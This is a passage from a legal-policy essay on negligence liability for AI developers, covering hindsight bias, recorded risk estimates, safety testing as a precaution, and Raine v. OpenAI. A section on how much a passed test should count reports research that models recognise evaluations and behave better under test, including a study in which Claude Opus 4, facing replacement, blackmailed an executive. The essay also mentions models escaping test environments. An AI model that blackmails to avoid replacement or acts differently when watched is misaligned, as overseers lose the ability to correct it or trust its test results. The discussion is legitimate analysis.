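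Weil expects each side to call its own experts and the jury to choose between them. He says the jury should ask how large the people who trained and deployed the system should have thought the risk was at the time, not how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Rules of evidence may narrow the disagreement, because federal judges and judges in many states can exclude expert testimony that doesn't rest on a reliable method. A personal guess about the likelihood of human extinction might be excluded, whereas an estimate based on how often the model helped testers write a computer worm would have a better chance of being admitted.

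Some experts will still disagree, and a developer will be tempted to choose the one who suits it. The customary care standard would make this easier, because it lets a professional follow a respectable minority school of thought, and LeCun's would qualify. Under ordinary reasonable care, the developer can agree with LeCun but still needs a good reason to be 99% sure that everyone else is wrong. Tests showing that its own model couldn't write a working worm would help much more than pointing out that the pessimists have been wrong before.

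### Whether public warnings prove foresight

Plaintiffs will quote the companies' own warnings. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, notes that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and treats this as recognition of the risk. After Coxon resigned, Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction (quoted in Fortune (2026) and Axios). After such statements, a company would struggle to claim that it had never considered the possibility of losing control of an AI system.

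That doesn't mean the developer foresaw the worm, and the patients would still have to prove proximate cause. If the release was careless only because the model might escape human control, patients injured by criminals who used it exactly as they intended have a weak case. Someone injured by an agent that broke out of its test environment would have a much stronger one. But *Acting with AI* argues that general foresight of alignment failures may establish a duty of care but won't settle how to divide the fault among several parties.

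The warnings also reveal little about the size of a risk. A person who says that AI "could" kill everyone might be thinking of a 0.1% chance or a 50% chance.

The source and date of a warning also matter. Hubinger wrote that his figure was what he "personally" thought. In federal court, a company usually can't exclude an employee's statement as hearsay if it concerns a matter within the employee's job, but California's rule is narrower and generally requires that the employee had authority to speak for the company. Coxon had already resigned when he posted. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), Paul Christiano, an influential safety researcher, warned of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control while announcing that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team. He had presumably formed that opinion before he arrived.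 A warning in September 2026 is also poor evidence of what a company believed when it released a model a year earlier.

A defendant could even use Hubinger's comments in its favor. If someone harmed by a model released in 2026 cites his 10% estimate, the developer can reply that Hubinger said the risk from models at that time was low.

These statements are better evidence of how thoroughly a developer should have investigated the risks. A company whose senior researchers think its technology might kill everyone has an obvious reason to investigate smaller disasters too. Such a company would struggle to defend a risk estimate that one engineer copied from an old file.

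### What hindsight does to the estimate

By the time a jury considers the 0.1% estimate, the attack has happened. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how much knowing the outcome matters. They showed 76 Stanford undergraduates a slide show, with a half-hour audio tape, about a drawbridge in Duluth that might trap ice and debris in winter and flood the land upstream. The city could prevent this by employing an operator through the winter to raise the bridge, at a cost of $100,000 a year. A flood would do $1 million of damage, so the operator was worth paying for if the chance of a flood was above 10% a year.

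The students were in three groups. The first heard a planning hearing and decided whether the city should hire the operator. The second heard the same evidence in a trial, held after the city had decided not to hire the operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. They had to decide whether the risk had been high enough to justify hiring one, using only what the city knew when it made its decision. The third group heard the same trial, but the judge also warned them about hindsight and asked them to imagine how things might have turned out differently.

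| Group | Students | Thought the city should hire, or should have hired, the operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning hearing | 25 | 6 (24%) |
| Trial | 26 | 15 (57.7%) |
| Trial with a warning about hindsight | 25 | 14 (56.0%) |

Three quarters of the students who didn't know about the flood thought the precaution wasn't worth its cost, but a majority of those who did know thought the city had been negligent. The judge's warning made almost no difference. Students who knew about the flood also gave higher estimates of its probability. However, among students who favored the precaution, the average estimate was about 18% with hindsight and about 16% without it, and the gap was similarly small among those who opposed it. Some students may have decided whether the probability was above or below 10% and then chosen a number to match.

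The task is almost the same as the jury's in the hospital case, where the cost and the harm are known and the verdict depends on one probability. But the experiment was small, and the students decided without discussing the case as a jury would. Kamin and Rachlinski also didn't tell them that the plaintiff had the burden of proof. Telling them might have reduced the number who found the city liable. A trial may also make people think about blame in a way that a planning meeting doesn't.

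Later research mostly supports the finding, although none of it repeats the Duluth experiment exactly. Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, ran ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 people. When an act turned out badly, participants thought that harm had been more probable, and were therefore more inclined to call the act negligent. A 2016 study by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan, summarized in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, found that hindsight biases judges too. But FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts to replicate the 1975 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff that began this research. One, with 890 participants, succeeded, and two failed.

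*Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that using hindsight isn't always a mistake, because an outcome can be real evidence of how likely it was beforehand. Suppose that before the attack, a juror would have been 90% sure that the chance of it was 0.1%, and 10% sure that it was 0.5%. Her average estimate would have been 0.14%, so she would have agreed that the monitoring system wasn't worth buying. The attack is five times as likely if the higher figure is right, so after learning of it she should be about 36% sure of that figure. Her average estimate rises to 0.24%, and the system now looks worth buying.

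A juror can reason well and still reach the wrong verdict if her mind was changed by evidence the developer didn't have, because the jury has to judge the developer by what it could have known. Weil told Filan that he isn't very worried about jurors' mistakes, as long as they aren't systematically biased in one direction. Kamin and Rachlinski's results suggest that they may be.

If juries overestimate risks in hindsight, careful developers will sometimes spend too much on precautions. A company that expects a jury to more than double its honest estimate of a risk would pay $20 million to prevent $10 million of harm. But Kamin and Rachlinski also suggest that people may underestimate dangers that haven't happened yet. That seems quite likely in a company racing to release a product, so a harsh jury might partly correct for a developer's optimism, though nobody has shown that the two errors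 are the same size.

Remedies for hindsight bias have been hard to find. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest verdict forms that make jurors write down other ways events could have gone, since asking people to state alternatives has worked better than asking them to imagine some. Another idea is to split the trial, so that jurors decide whether the defendant was careless before they hear what happened. But jurors would probably guess that harm occurred, because people don't usually sue without it. Bigus and Georgiou (2025), in *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias*, used a mathematical model to study auditors, who face the same problem when a company they approved collapses. They found that neither capping damages nor requiring gross negligence is generally a good remedy.

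### Recording the estimate before release

A developer can help itself by writing down its estimate of a risk before the outcome is known. Kneer and Skoczeń found that having an expert fix the probability counteracted hindsight bias. A dated estimate might have some of the same effect, though probably less if it comes from the defendant, whom jurors have good reason to distrust. It also wouldn't correct what *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* calls outcome bias, the tendency to assume that people who cause accidents must have been careless.

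A good record of a risk estimate would describe the harm, give a range rather than a single number, list the evidence, include the views of anyone who disagreed and keep earlier versions. If the estimate was 0.5% in March and 0.1% in May, and nobody ran a new test in between, the patients have strong evidence that the developer shaded it downward. If the figure fell because the team had fixed a weakness in the model, the developer can use that to explain the drop.

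Such records can hurt the company in court. Mukherjee and Chang note that plaintiffs can use internal safety reports to prove what a company knew, and jurors sometimes punish a firm for having calculated a risk. But if records did protect developers, every developer would have a reason to record a low estimate of the risk. Outside review would help with that. METR, an independent research group, reviewed the assessment by Bowman and colleagues, and Anthropic published the review alongside it.

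A developer could also compare its risk estimates with what happened. One attack can't show that an estimate of 0.1% was too low, but a long record can reveal a pattern of low estimates. Suppose a company recorded a 1% chance of a serious incident for each of fifty releases, and five of them led to one. If the estimates were accurate, the chance of at least five incidents would be less than one in five thousand, so a jury could reasonably doubt the company's other figures. This works only for incidents common enough to count. A developer may predict those very well and still have little idea how likely a worm is to reach thousands of hospitals.

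## Whether safety evaluations count as precautions

Developers base many of their risk estimates on safety evaluations, but it is hard to say how much these tests count in a negligence case. Testing a model does not by itself make it less dangerous, yet a company that releases a powerful model without testing it looks careless.

Similarly, a driver who changes lanes without checking her mirror is careless, even though checking doesn't itself move a cyclist out of the way. Seeing the cyclist and changing lanes anyway is worse.

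### Three answers

A court could treat a safety evaluation in any of these ways:

- as a precaution in its own right, so that a developer has taken some care just by testing its model
- as a precaution only if the results can change what the developer does
- as no precaution at all, only evidence of what the developer knew when it released the model

Van der Merwe and colleagues list evaluations alongside safeguards as precautions that AI companies can take. The difficult case is a company that runs an evaluation and ignores the result.

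Suppose two companies, Aster and Birch, each build an agent that handles repeat prescriptions for pharmacies. Each tests its agent on 10,000 simulated prescriptions, and each agent gets the dose wrong in 40 of them. Each company expects 100,000 real prescriptions in the first year, which at the same error rate means about 400 wrong doses. If one in twenty causes a serious injury costing $500,000, that is 20 injuries and $10 million of harm. Pharmacists could check the agent's work for $2 million a year and catch three-quarters of the mistakes, preventing $7.5 million of harm.

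Aster pays for the pharmacists, while Birch releases its agent unchanged. A third company, Cedar, releases an identical agent without testing it or hiring pharmacists. Each agent then poisons a patient.

| How the court treats testing | Aster | Birch | Cedar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A precaution in its own right | Took two precautions | Took one precaution | Took none |
| A precaution only if the results can change the decision | Took two precautions | Took one at most, then ignored what it learned | Took none |
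| Only evidence of knowledge | Knew the danger and reduced it | Knew the danger and did nothing | May not have known |

Giving Birch credit just for testing is hard to defend. Its patients were in exactly as much danger as Cedar's, and Birch knew it.

Treating the test only as evidence of knowledge works well for Birch's case but can't fully explain what Cedar did wrong. Cedar may have had no particular reason to think its agent needed pharmacists. A court could say that Cedar should have known because a test would have revealed the mistakes, but that assumes Cedar should have run the test, which makes testing part of reasonable care.

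A test is therefore best treated as a precaution if its results can change what the developer does, even if they end up changing nothing. If Aster's test had found no mistakes, Aster could reasonably have released its agent without pharmacists, and the test would still have been worth running because a bad result would have led to a different decision. Birch's test was a precaution only if Birch was open to changing its plans. To decide that, a jury could look at whether the company defined failure in advance, whether it left time to fix problems, and whether anyone had the authority to delay the launch.

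Testing before release matters most when the developer can't fix the model afterwards. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that publishes a model's weights without properly testing whether the model might persuade users to harm themselves. A teenager downloads the model, and it persuades him to harm himself. The developer can't recall or patch every copy, so testing before release was its last good chance to act. A company that runs the model on its own servers can find and fix some problems later.

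Testing can also be dangerous. In one of van der Merwe and colleagues' hypotheticals, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm so that they can assess its abilities, and the worm escapes and spreads to millions of machines. During an actual test, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. A developer therefore has to take reasonable care both in deciding whether to test and in running the tests.

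### The duty to test in products and drug law

Courts have required manufacturers to test dangerous products for decades, as the Fifth Circuit did with asbestos in *Borel*. *Bichler v. Eli Lilly* (1982), a drug case from New York, shows most clearly how such a claim works. In 1953 Joyce Bichler's mother took DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages. Bichler developed cancer as a teenager. The jury reached its verdict through a series of questions, and its answers included the following:

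1. A reasonably prudent manufacturer would have foreseen in 1953 that DES might cause cancer in the children of women who took it.
2. Foreseeing this, it would have tested DES on pregnant mice before selling it.
3. The tests would have shown that DES caused cancer in the offspring.
4. Knowing this, it would not have sold DES for use in pregnancy.

New York's highest court upheld the $500,000 verdict. The jury reasoned from what the company should have foreseen to a precaution it should have taken, which was to keep the drug off the market for that use. The test connects the two because it would have turned a suspicion into knowledge that the company had to act on. Such claims can also involve a lot of hindsight. By the time of the trial, DES was known to cause cancer, and the jurors had to imagine what a careful company would have suspected more than 25 years earlier.

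Other courts have doubted that failing to test is a wrong in itself. In *Kociemba v. G.D. Searle* (1989), a case about a contraceptive device, a federal judge in Minnesota reasoned that if a company designs and makes a product safely and gives adequate warnings, its failure to test can't hurt anyone. He therefore treated the duty to test as part of the duties to design carefully and to warn. In *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare* (1999), a California appeals court refused to recognize a separate claim for failing to run long-term tests on silicone breast implants. The court said that liability for not running tests whose results were unknown would be "beyond the pale of any California tort doctrine we can identify."

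This matters for the suits against OpenAI, many of which are in California. Adam Raine's parents allege careless design and failure to warn, among other things, but don't separately claim failure to test. They use the allegedly rushed testing to help show that the design was careless.

Drug law also gives juries an official minimum that AI law lacks. A drug company has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration before it can sell a new drug, so a jury can at least start from the tests the agency required. Fathom sympathizes with the juror who has to decide whether an AI company chose reasonable evaluations ten years earlier, when the field was new and messy. That is difficult, but the *Bichler* jury decided a similar question after a longer gap, with the help of experts.

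### Whether more testing would have prevented the injury

Cedar's patient can easily show that Cedar should have tested its agent, but she also has to show that testing would have prevented her injury. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil thinks people injured by AI will often fail to meet this requirement, because a model's inner workings are so opaque that a plaintiff may be unable to connect a missing test to a harmful malfunction. Weil offers this as a reason for strict liability, under which the patient would only have to connect her injury to the agent.

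The patient has to show that testing would more likely than not have prevented her injury. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the test would have revealed the problem, an 80% chance that Cedar would then have hired pharmacists, and a 75% chance that they would have caught the mistake that injured her. Each step is likely, but the chance of all three is only 48% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75), so she narrowly loses.

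Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the rules when causation is this hard to prove. If a company fails to warn of a danger, the injured person would normally have to prove that she would have read and obeyed a warning. Many courts instead apply a "heeding presumption", which assumes that she would have unless the company produces evidence that she wouldn't.

A court could similarly presume that a developer would have heeded its own test. In the example, that removes the second step and raises the patient's chance to 60%, so she wins. The presumption seems fair, because to rebut it, a developer would have to say that it would have released the model despite an alarming result.

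The House of Lords addressed this argument in *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A doctor failed to come when a nurse reported that a two-year-old boy was struggling to breathe, and he later suffered serious brain damage. The doctor said that even if she had come, she would not have put a tube into his airway, which was the only thing that would have prevented the damage. The court held that a defendant can't escape liability by saying she would then have made another careless mistake. But the boy's family still lost, because experts persuaded the trial judge that a competent doctor might reasonably have decided against the tube. By the same reasoning, an AI developer should escape liability for a missing test if a careful company could have seen the test's likely result and still reasonably released the model unchanged.

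Ramakrishnan also relies on Judge Calabresi's decision in *Zuchowicz v. United States*. In 1989 a Navy hospital mistakenly told Patricia Zuchowicz to take twice the maximum recommended dose of the drug Danocrine. She developed a rare lung disease and died. The government admitted that the hospital had been careless, but the drug might have caused the disease even at the correct dose. Under Calabresi's rule, a court could infer that the overdose had caused her illness, since prescribing an overdose is careless precisely because it makes such side effects more likely. The government then had to show otherwise.

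An overdose is an imperfect comparison for a missing test, because an overdose puts more of the drug into the patient's body, whereas skipping a test adds nothing to the model. *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), which Ramakrishnan also cites, might be a closer comparison. It concerns a failure to search, and a search, like a safety test, helps only if it finds something in time. A sailor had gone overboard, and the crew noticed he was missing more than five hours after he was last seen. The captain decided not to search. Nobody could prove that a search would have found the sailor alive, but the court still made the shipowner pay full damages.

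Even a lenient court should ask whether the missing test was aimed at the danger that caused the injury. Skipping a test of whether a model could help terrorists make a virus doesn't make the model more likely to give a patient the wrong dose.

Plaintiffs suing AI developers also have an advantage that Gardner's family lacked. Nobody could repeat the voyage and search for him, but if a developer has kept a copy of the old model, experts can run the test it didn't run, even years later. They can count how often the model gets a dose wrong without understanding its inner workings, which answers much of Weil's worry about opacity, at least for the first step. The experiment is imperfect because the experts know what to look for and may have better tests than the developer had, so a court would have to limit them to tests that a reasonable developer could have run at the time.

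### Raine v. OpenAI

*Raine v. OpenAI* is the best-known dispute about AI testing. Adam Raine was sixteen when he died in April 2025, and the version of ChatGPT he had been using ran on a model called GPT-4o. His parents' *First Amended Complaint* gives this account of how OpenAI released it:

- OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, learned that Google would present a new model on May 14 and moved the launch to May 13.
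- To meet that date, OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week.
- Safety staff asked for more time for red-teaming, and Altman personally overruled them.
- An employee later said that the company had planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch."

The last allegation may be the most damaging. If OpenAI had settled on the date regardless of the test results, it was in the same position Birch would be in if Birch had never been open to changing its plans.

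In its formal answer, which Ramakrishnan quotes, OpenAI says that GPT-4o passed "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health". OpenAI also denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. According to Bloomberg Law, it relies on Raine's statements that he had thought about suicide repeatedly for several years before he used ChatGPT.

Both sides could be right about the test results. The Raines say that OpenAI originally tested GPT-4o with one harmful request at a time, and that the model scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions. In August 2025, OpenAI published results from longer conversations, which are closer to how people use ChatGPT. The Raines report that GPT-4o scored only 73.5% in the same category on these tests. Later that month, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

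Testers often choose difficult conversations, so a score of 73.5% doesn't mean that ChatGPT failed about a quarter of the users who asked about self-harm. OpenAI also updated GPT-4o after its launch, so the version it tested in 2025 may not have been the original one. But if the Raines are right about the earlier tests, OpenAI's perfect score was little evidence about the conversations that mattered most.

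That is a better argument than the one about the rushed week. A company could learn more from a week of simulating thousands of long conversations than from six months of asking single questions. The jury should care more about what OpenAI tested than about how long the testing took.

OpenAI may try to keep the later results out of the trial by arguing that its new tests were a safety improvement. California generally doesn't let plaintiffs use a defendant's later safety improvements to prove that it was careless earlier. But the California Supreme Court held in 1974 that this rule doesn't apply to strict liability claims, which the Raines have also made.

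Causation could be harder for the Raines to prove. They would have to show that better tests would have revealed the weakness, that OpenAI would or should have fixed it, and that the fix would have helped Adam. The 73.5% score is good evidence that a test of long conversations would have revealed something. Adam died eleven months after the launch, so delaying it by a few months might not have been enough, and OpenAI would have had to change the model.

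One of the Raines' strongest accusations could work against them here. They allege that OpenAI kept GPT-4o available even after acknowledging that its safeguards weakened in long conversations. If so, OpenAI might also have released it in 2024 despite a bad test result. The *Bolitho* rule would resolve this problem, because a company shouldn't escape liability for failing to test by saying it would have carelessly ignored the results.

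OpenAI can also argue that a fix would not have helped, since it says ChatGPT had urged Adam more than 100 times to seek help. The Raines could reply that he needed a model that would stop discussing suicide methods. They also allege that just before launch, OpenAI stopped instructing ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm and instead instructed it not to end such conversations. If a jury decides that this change was careless and contributed to his death, the Raines could win without proving anything about testing.

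No court appears to have ruled on the testing dispute as of December 2026. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, Judge Stephen Murphy (2026) only coordinated *Raine* with similar suits. OpenAI (2025) has said that the Raines quoted their son's conversations selectively, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal. In December 2025, the company reported that the family wanted to keep only some of them sealed. The allegation about the single week also appears in other complaints, including the *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), which a mother filed in June over the death of her daughter Alice.

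### How much a passed test should count

OpenAI's defense depends partly on how well a passed test predicts what a model will do with real users. In April 2025, the company released an update that made GPT-4o flatter people excessively, which its tests had not predicted. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases was specifically for flattery. The company began withdrawing the update within days.

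Even a good test can miss a rare problem. A model that makes no mistakes in 1,000 test conversations could still have a true failure rate of about 0.3%, because a model with that rate has roughly a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 (0.997^1000). At that rate, it would fail about 3,000 times in a million real conversations. A developer with hundreds of millions of users therefore needs either very large tests or good monitoring after release.

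A more unusual problem is that some models can tell when someone is testing them. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models a mixture of test conversations and real ones. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test conversation as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

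Models may also behave better when they think they are in a test. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) put Claude Opus 4 in an invented company that was about to replace it, and gave it embarrassing information about an executive. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. This doesn't prove that suspecting a test made it behave better, since the runs may have differed in other ways. Anthropic found stronger evidence later that year with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognizing a test, the model misbehaved more in some situations.

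By February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, had concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use. In the Volkswagen diesel scandal, cars similarly recognized emissions tests and polluted less during them. Unlike Volkswagen, which programmed its cars to cheat, an AI developer usually doesn't intend this behavior. But a developer that has read this research knows that its model may behave differently in a test, so it can't reasonably rely on a passed test, as it might have in 2023, without checking further.

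The more likely a dangerous model is to pass a safety test, the less a developer learns from a pass. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerous, and that a safe model would always pass. If a dangerous model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass reduces the chance of danger to about 1%. If a dangerous model would recognize the test and pass 80% of the time, a pass reduces it only to about 8%.

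Weil expects courts to be more lenient with developers. Writing before OpenAI released GPT-5, he predicted that if the company did the standard red-teaming and evaluations, it would probably not be liable when someone bypassed the safeguards to run a huge internet scam. He thought this would probably be true even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. He may be right about some juries, since following industry custom is good evidence of care. But a company whose engineers distrust its safeguards has little reason to rely on standard tests, and a plaintiff who obtained the engineers' messages would have a much stronger case than Weil suggests.

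A jury should give a passed test as much weight as a careful developer would have given it before the injury. OpenAI shouldn't be held liable just because researchers discovered a year later that models often recognize tests. But its perfect score shouldn't help its defense if it knew, or should have known, in May 2024 that a model's answers to single questions were a poor guide to its behavior in long conversations.

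### Independent evaluators and safety cases

A jury may trust a test more if someone other than the developer ran it. Kierans and colleagues recommend aviation as a model because its software rules require outside validation as well as detailed records. They argue that these requirements have helped aviation companies innovate by making their liability less uncertain.

Outside evaluators have weaknesses too. The developer often chooses and pays them, and may give them little time or limited access to the model. Sharing a dangerous model is also risky. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer gives a model to a trusted outside group for testing, and a malicious insider there steals and misuses it. The developer could be liable in negligence if proper checks on the group would have revealed the problem.

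An evaluator that vouches for a model might itself be liable. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes that carried the Good Housekeeping seal. A California appeals court let her sue the magazine's publisher for carelessly endorsing them. The threat of such suits could make AI evaluators more careful, but it could also discourage small research groups from evaluating models.

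Outside certification failed to catch a serious problem with breast implants in Europe. A French company called PIP filled implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid it from inspectors while a German firm, TÜV Rheinland, was certifying its quality controls. In 2017 the EU's highest court held that the certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the implants, although it had to act on signs of trouble. A French appeals court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. An AI evaluator that reviews a developer's paperwork without testing the model could easily miss a problem in the same way.

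A safety case can help a jury understand what the tests were supposed to prove. It is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear energy and other dangerous industries already use safety cases, and that researchers have begun adapting them to AI.

In its safety case, Aster might claim that its agent will seriously injure no more than ten patients a year. To support this, it would have to show that the agent gets about 0.4% of doses wrong, that pharmacists catch three-quarters of those mistakes, and that one in twenty of the rest causes a serious injury. Aster should then expect about five injuries a year. A critic could ask whether simulated prescriptions are as messy as real ones and whether tired pharmacists would catch fewer mistakes. If they caught only a quarter, Aster should expect about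 15 injuries, and its argument would fail. Critics could not examine these assumptions if Aster said only that the agent had passed its tests.

A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. The engineers who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and an independent adviser had failed to challenge them. The best protection against this is probably to assign someone to argue that the system is dangerous, and to give a jury that person's objections as well as the final safety case.

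### A legal presumption of care

Some proposals would protect developers from lawsuits if they pass outside checks. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier AI* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy writer and a fellow at Fathom, suggested that private bodies overseen by the government should certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from tort suits when customers misused their models. As first drafted in 2025, California's SB 813 would have given the developers of certified models a defense in injury suits, but the bill did not pass that year. Fathom supports independent verification organizations and standards that experts keep up to date, but says plaintiffs must still be able to have their cases heard in court.

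Kierans and colleagues would combine federal certification with limits on liability, as the Price-Anderson Act does for nuclear power. The limits would encourage developers to apply for certification, but would also reduce their reason to take precautions the certifier hadn't thought of. This is a serious drawback when the certifier's tests are unreliable.

A milder approach is a rebuttable presumption, under which a court assumes that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the plaintiff proves otherwise. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as originally passed, included one for developers that met its requirements, though only in cases brought by the attorney general. In an ordinary negligence case, such a presumption might change less than it appears to, because the plaintiff already has to prove that the developer was careless. It would matter mainly if the law required unusually strong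 evidence to overcome it, or if it stopped juries from inferring carelessness from a clear malfunction, an inference Ramakrishnan would allow. A certificate might also impress jurors regardless of the formal rule.

Complete immunity is much riskier. In 1995 Michigan passed a law that protected drug companies from most product liability suits if the Food and Drug Administration had approved the drug. Patients there generally couldn't sue over the painkiller Vioxx, even though its maker had withdrawn it because of heart risks. Michigan repealed the protection in 2023. The agency's tests are far more established than any test of an AI model, so there is less reason to give an AI certificate the same effect. Van der Merwe and colleagues also urge legislatures to be cautious about letting regulatory compliance block a suit, because courts usually treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient.

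If legislatures do adopt a presumption, they should limit it to the version of the model and the dangers that the certifier examined. A developer should lose the presumption if it hides unfavorable results or learns that the tests missed something important. Suppose a certifier had approved GPT-4o in May 2024 after testing it only with single questions about self-harm. A broad presumption would have helped OpenAI against the Raines even though the certifier had never examined the long conversations at the center of their case. Under a narrower presumption, the certificate would count as evidence only about single questions, and the jury would still have to decide whether OpenAI should have tested long conversations too.

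## Whether liability for known risks discourages developers from looking for them

A legal presumption in favor of certified developers would reward them for testing. Ordinary liability may discourage it, because a test that reveals a danger also gives injured people evidence to use in court. A company that cares only about money might therefore prefer not to run the test.

Suppose a developer tests its chatbot and learns that it makes some delusional users worse. If one of those users later attacks a relative, the relative can cite the test as evidence that the chatbot probably contributed, that the developer foresaw the danger, and that releasing the chatbot anyway was reckless. The developer can reply that careful companies run tests, but it can't be sure that a jury will agree. Ramakrishnan points out that after one worrying result, the developer may also have a reason not to investigate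 further or tell anyone.

He accepts that much of this reluctance would exist without lawsuits, because bad test results bring bad publicity. But he thinks the problem could be worse for AI than for other products. Regulators can require tests of chemicals and recalls of cars, whereas no comparable agency oversees AI, and most of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them.

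### Toxic chemicals

Someone who develops cancer decades after working with a chemical usually has to present scientific research showing that the chemical can cause it. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argues that this rule gives manufacturers "immunity for ignorance," because the victim usually has no case if the manufacturer hasn't done the research. The manufacturer is best placed to do it because it knows what is in the product and may keep the recipe secret. Victims rarely have the money or time, and the government tests few chemicals, partly because each study takes about six to eight years.

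Testing gives a manufacturer little legal protection. Some states excuse a company whose testing was state-of-the-art, but victims can often choose to sue in a state that doesn't. Even where the defense exists, a jury may decide that the testing fell slightly short of that standard, and the victim can then use any alarming results against the company. Margaret Berger, an expert on evidence law, made a similar argument the same year in "Eliminating General Causation," explaining why a company might rationally decide against testing its products and disclosing the results.

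Wagner reports that no toxicity research existed for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce. This is consistent with her argument but doesn't prove it, since testing is expensive and some companies would have skipped it anyway. She also blames weak regulation and markets that don't reward testing. In *Commons Ignorance* (2004), she argues that companies with a lot at stake also invest in discrediting public research. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2024), she adds that many have postponed or reduced their liability by controlling the research themselves.

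The argument applies mainly to slow, hidden harms, as Wagner acknowledges. AI developers can't count on the same protection when a model causes obvious harm. A family with chat logs doesn't need the company's research to show which chatbot the victim was using or what it wrote. But suppose that months of conversation with a companion chatbot make teenagers slightly more likely to become depressed. No single log would show this. Someone would have to compare thousands of users, and the company has most of the data.

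### Whether Cedar should test

A company's incentive to test for risks depends on how the law treats companies that don't test. Suppose that before Cedar released its untested prescription agent, it thought there was a 50% chance that the agent made dangerous mistakes, which would cause $10 million of harm. A $500,000 test would show whether it did. If so, Cedar could spend $2 million on pharmacists, who would prevent three-quarters of the harm.

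For society, the test is worth running. Without it, there is a 50% chance of $10 million in harm, so the expected cost is $5 million. With it, the expected cost is $2.75 million, which is $500,000 for the test plus a 50% chance of both paying $2 million for pharmacists and suffering the remaining $2.5 million in harm.

Cedar considers only its own expected costs, which the table shows in millions of dollars. In every row except the last, Cedar is assumed not to be liable for the remaining injuries if it tests the agent and hires pharmacists when they are needed.

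| What the law counts | Cedar doesn't test | Cedar tests and acts on the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only actual knowledge | 0 | 1.5 |
| Constructive knowledge too, and patients always win | 5 | 1.5 |
| Constructive knowledge too, but patients win one case in five | 1 | 1.5 |
| Constructive knowledge too, patients win half their cases, and juries hold a bad test result against Cedar | 2.5 | 3 |

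If only actual knowledge counts, Cedar saves $1.5 million by staying ignorant. If constructive knowledge counts too, ignorance costs Cedar $5 million when patients can prove their cases. Cedar would then run the test only if patients would win more than 30% of the time. They might win less often if they couldn't show that the agent caused their injuries or that a test would have revealed the fault. Counting constructive knowledge therefore gives manufacturers little more reason to test the chemicals Wagner describes, because a victim who can't prove causation loses regardless of what the manufacturer should have known.

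The last row covers the case where juries punish a company for what it found. Suppose Cedar tests its agent, hires pharmacists, and some patients are injured anyway. They show the jury the bad test result, win 40% of their cases, and receive three times their losses with punitive damages. This costs Cedar $3 million whenever the test reveals a fault (40% of $2.5 million, times three), or $1.5 million on average. Cedar would then test only if it expected to lose more than 60% of the cases patients would bring against it for not testing.

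Real companies have reasons to test besides avoiding liability, since pharmacies would soon stop using an AI agent that poisoned their customers. Ramakrishnan warns against assuming either that AI companies care only about money or that they are much more altruistic than other manufacturers.

Even under strict liability, plaintiffs seeking punitive damages would want evidence of what a company foresaw. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability might make matters worse overall, because it gives companies even more to lose from evidence of causation. He gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish its model's weights. If a criminal uses a downloaded copy in a cyberattack, the victims may never learn which model he used, whereas a developer that runs the model on its own servers can keep logs. Publishing the weights is therefore more dangerous for the public but may be safer for the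 developer. Negligence gives the developer a reason to hesitate that strict liability does not, because a jury might decide that publishing the weights was careless.

This is a good argument about harms that are hard to trace, but when harms are easy to trace, strict liability encourages testing. If Cedar had to pay for every injury, it would expect to pay $5 million without the test and $2.75 million with it.

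### The Pinto

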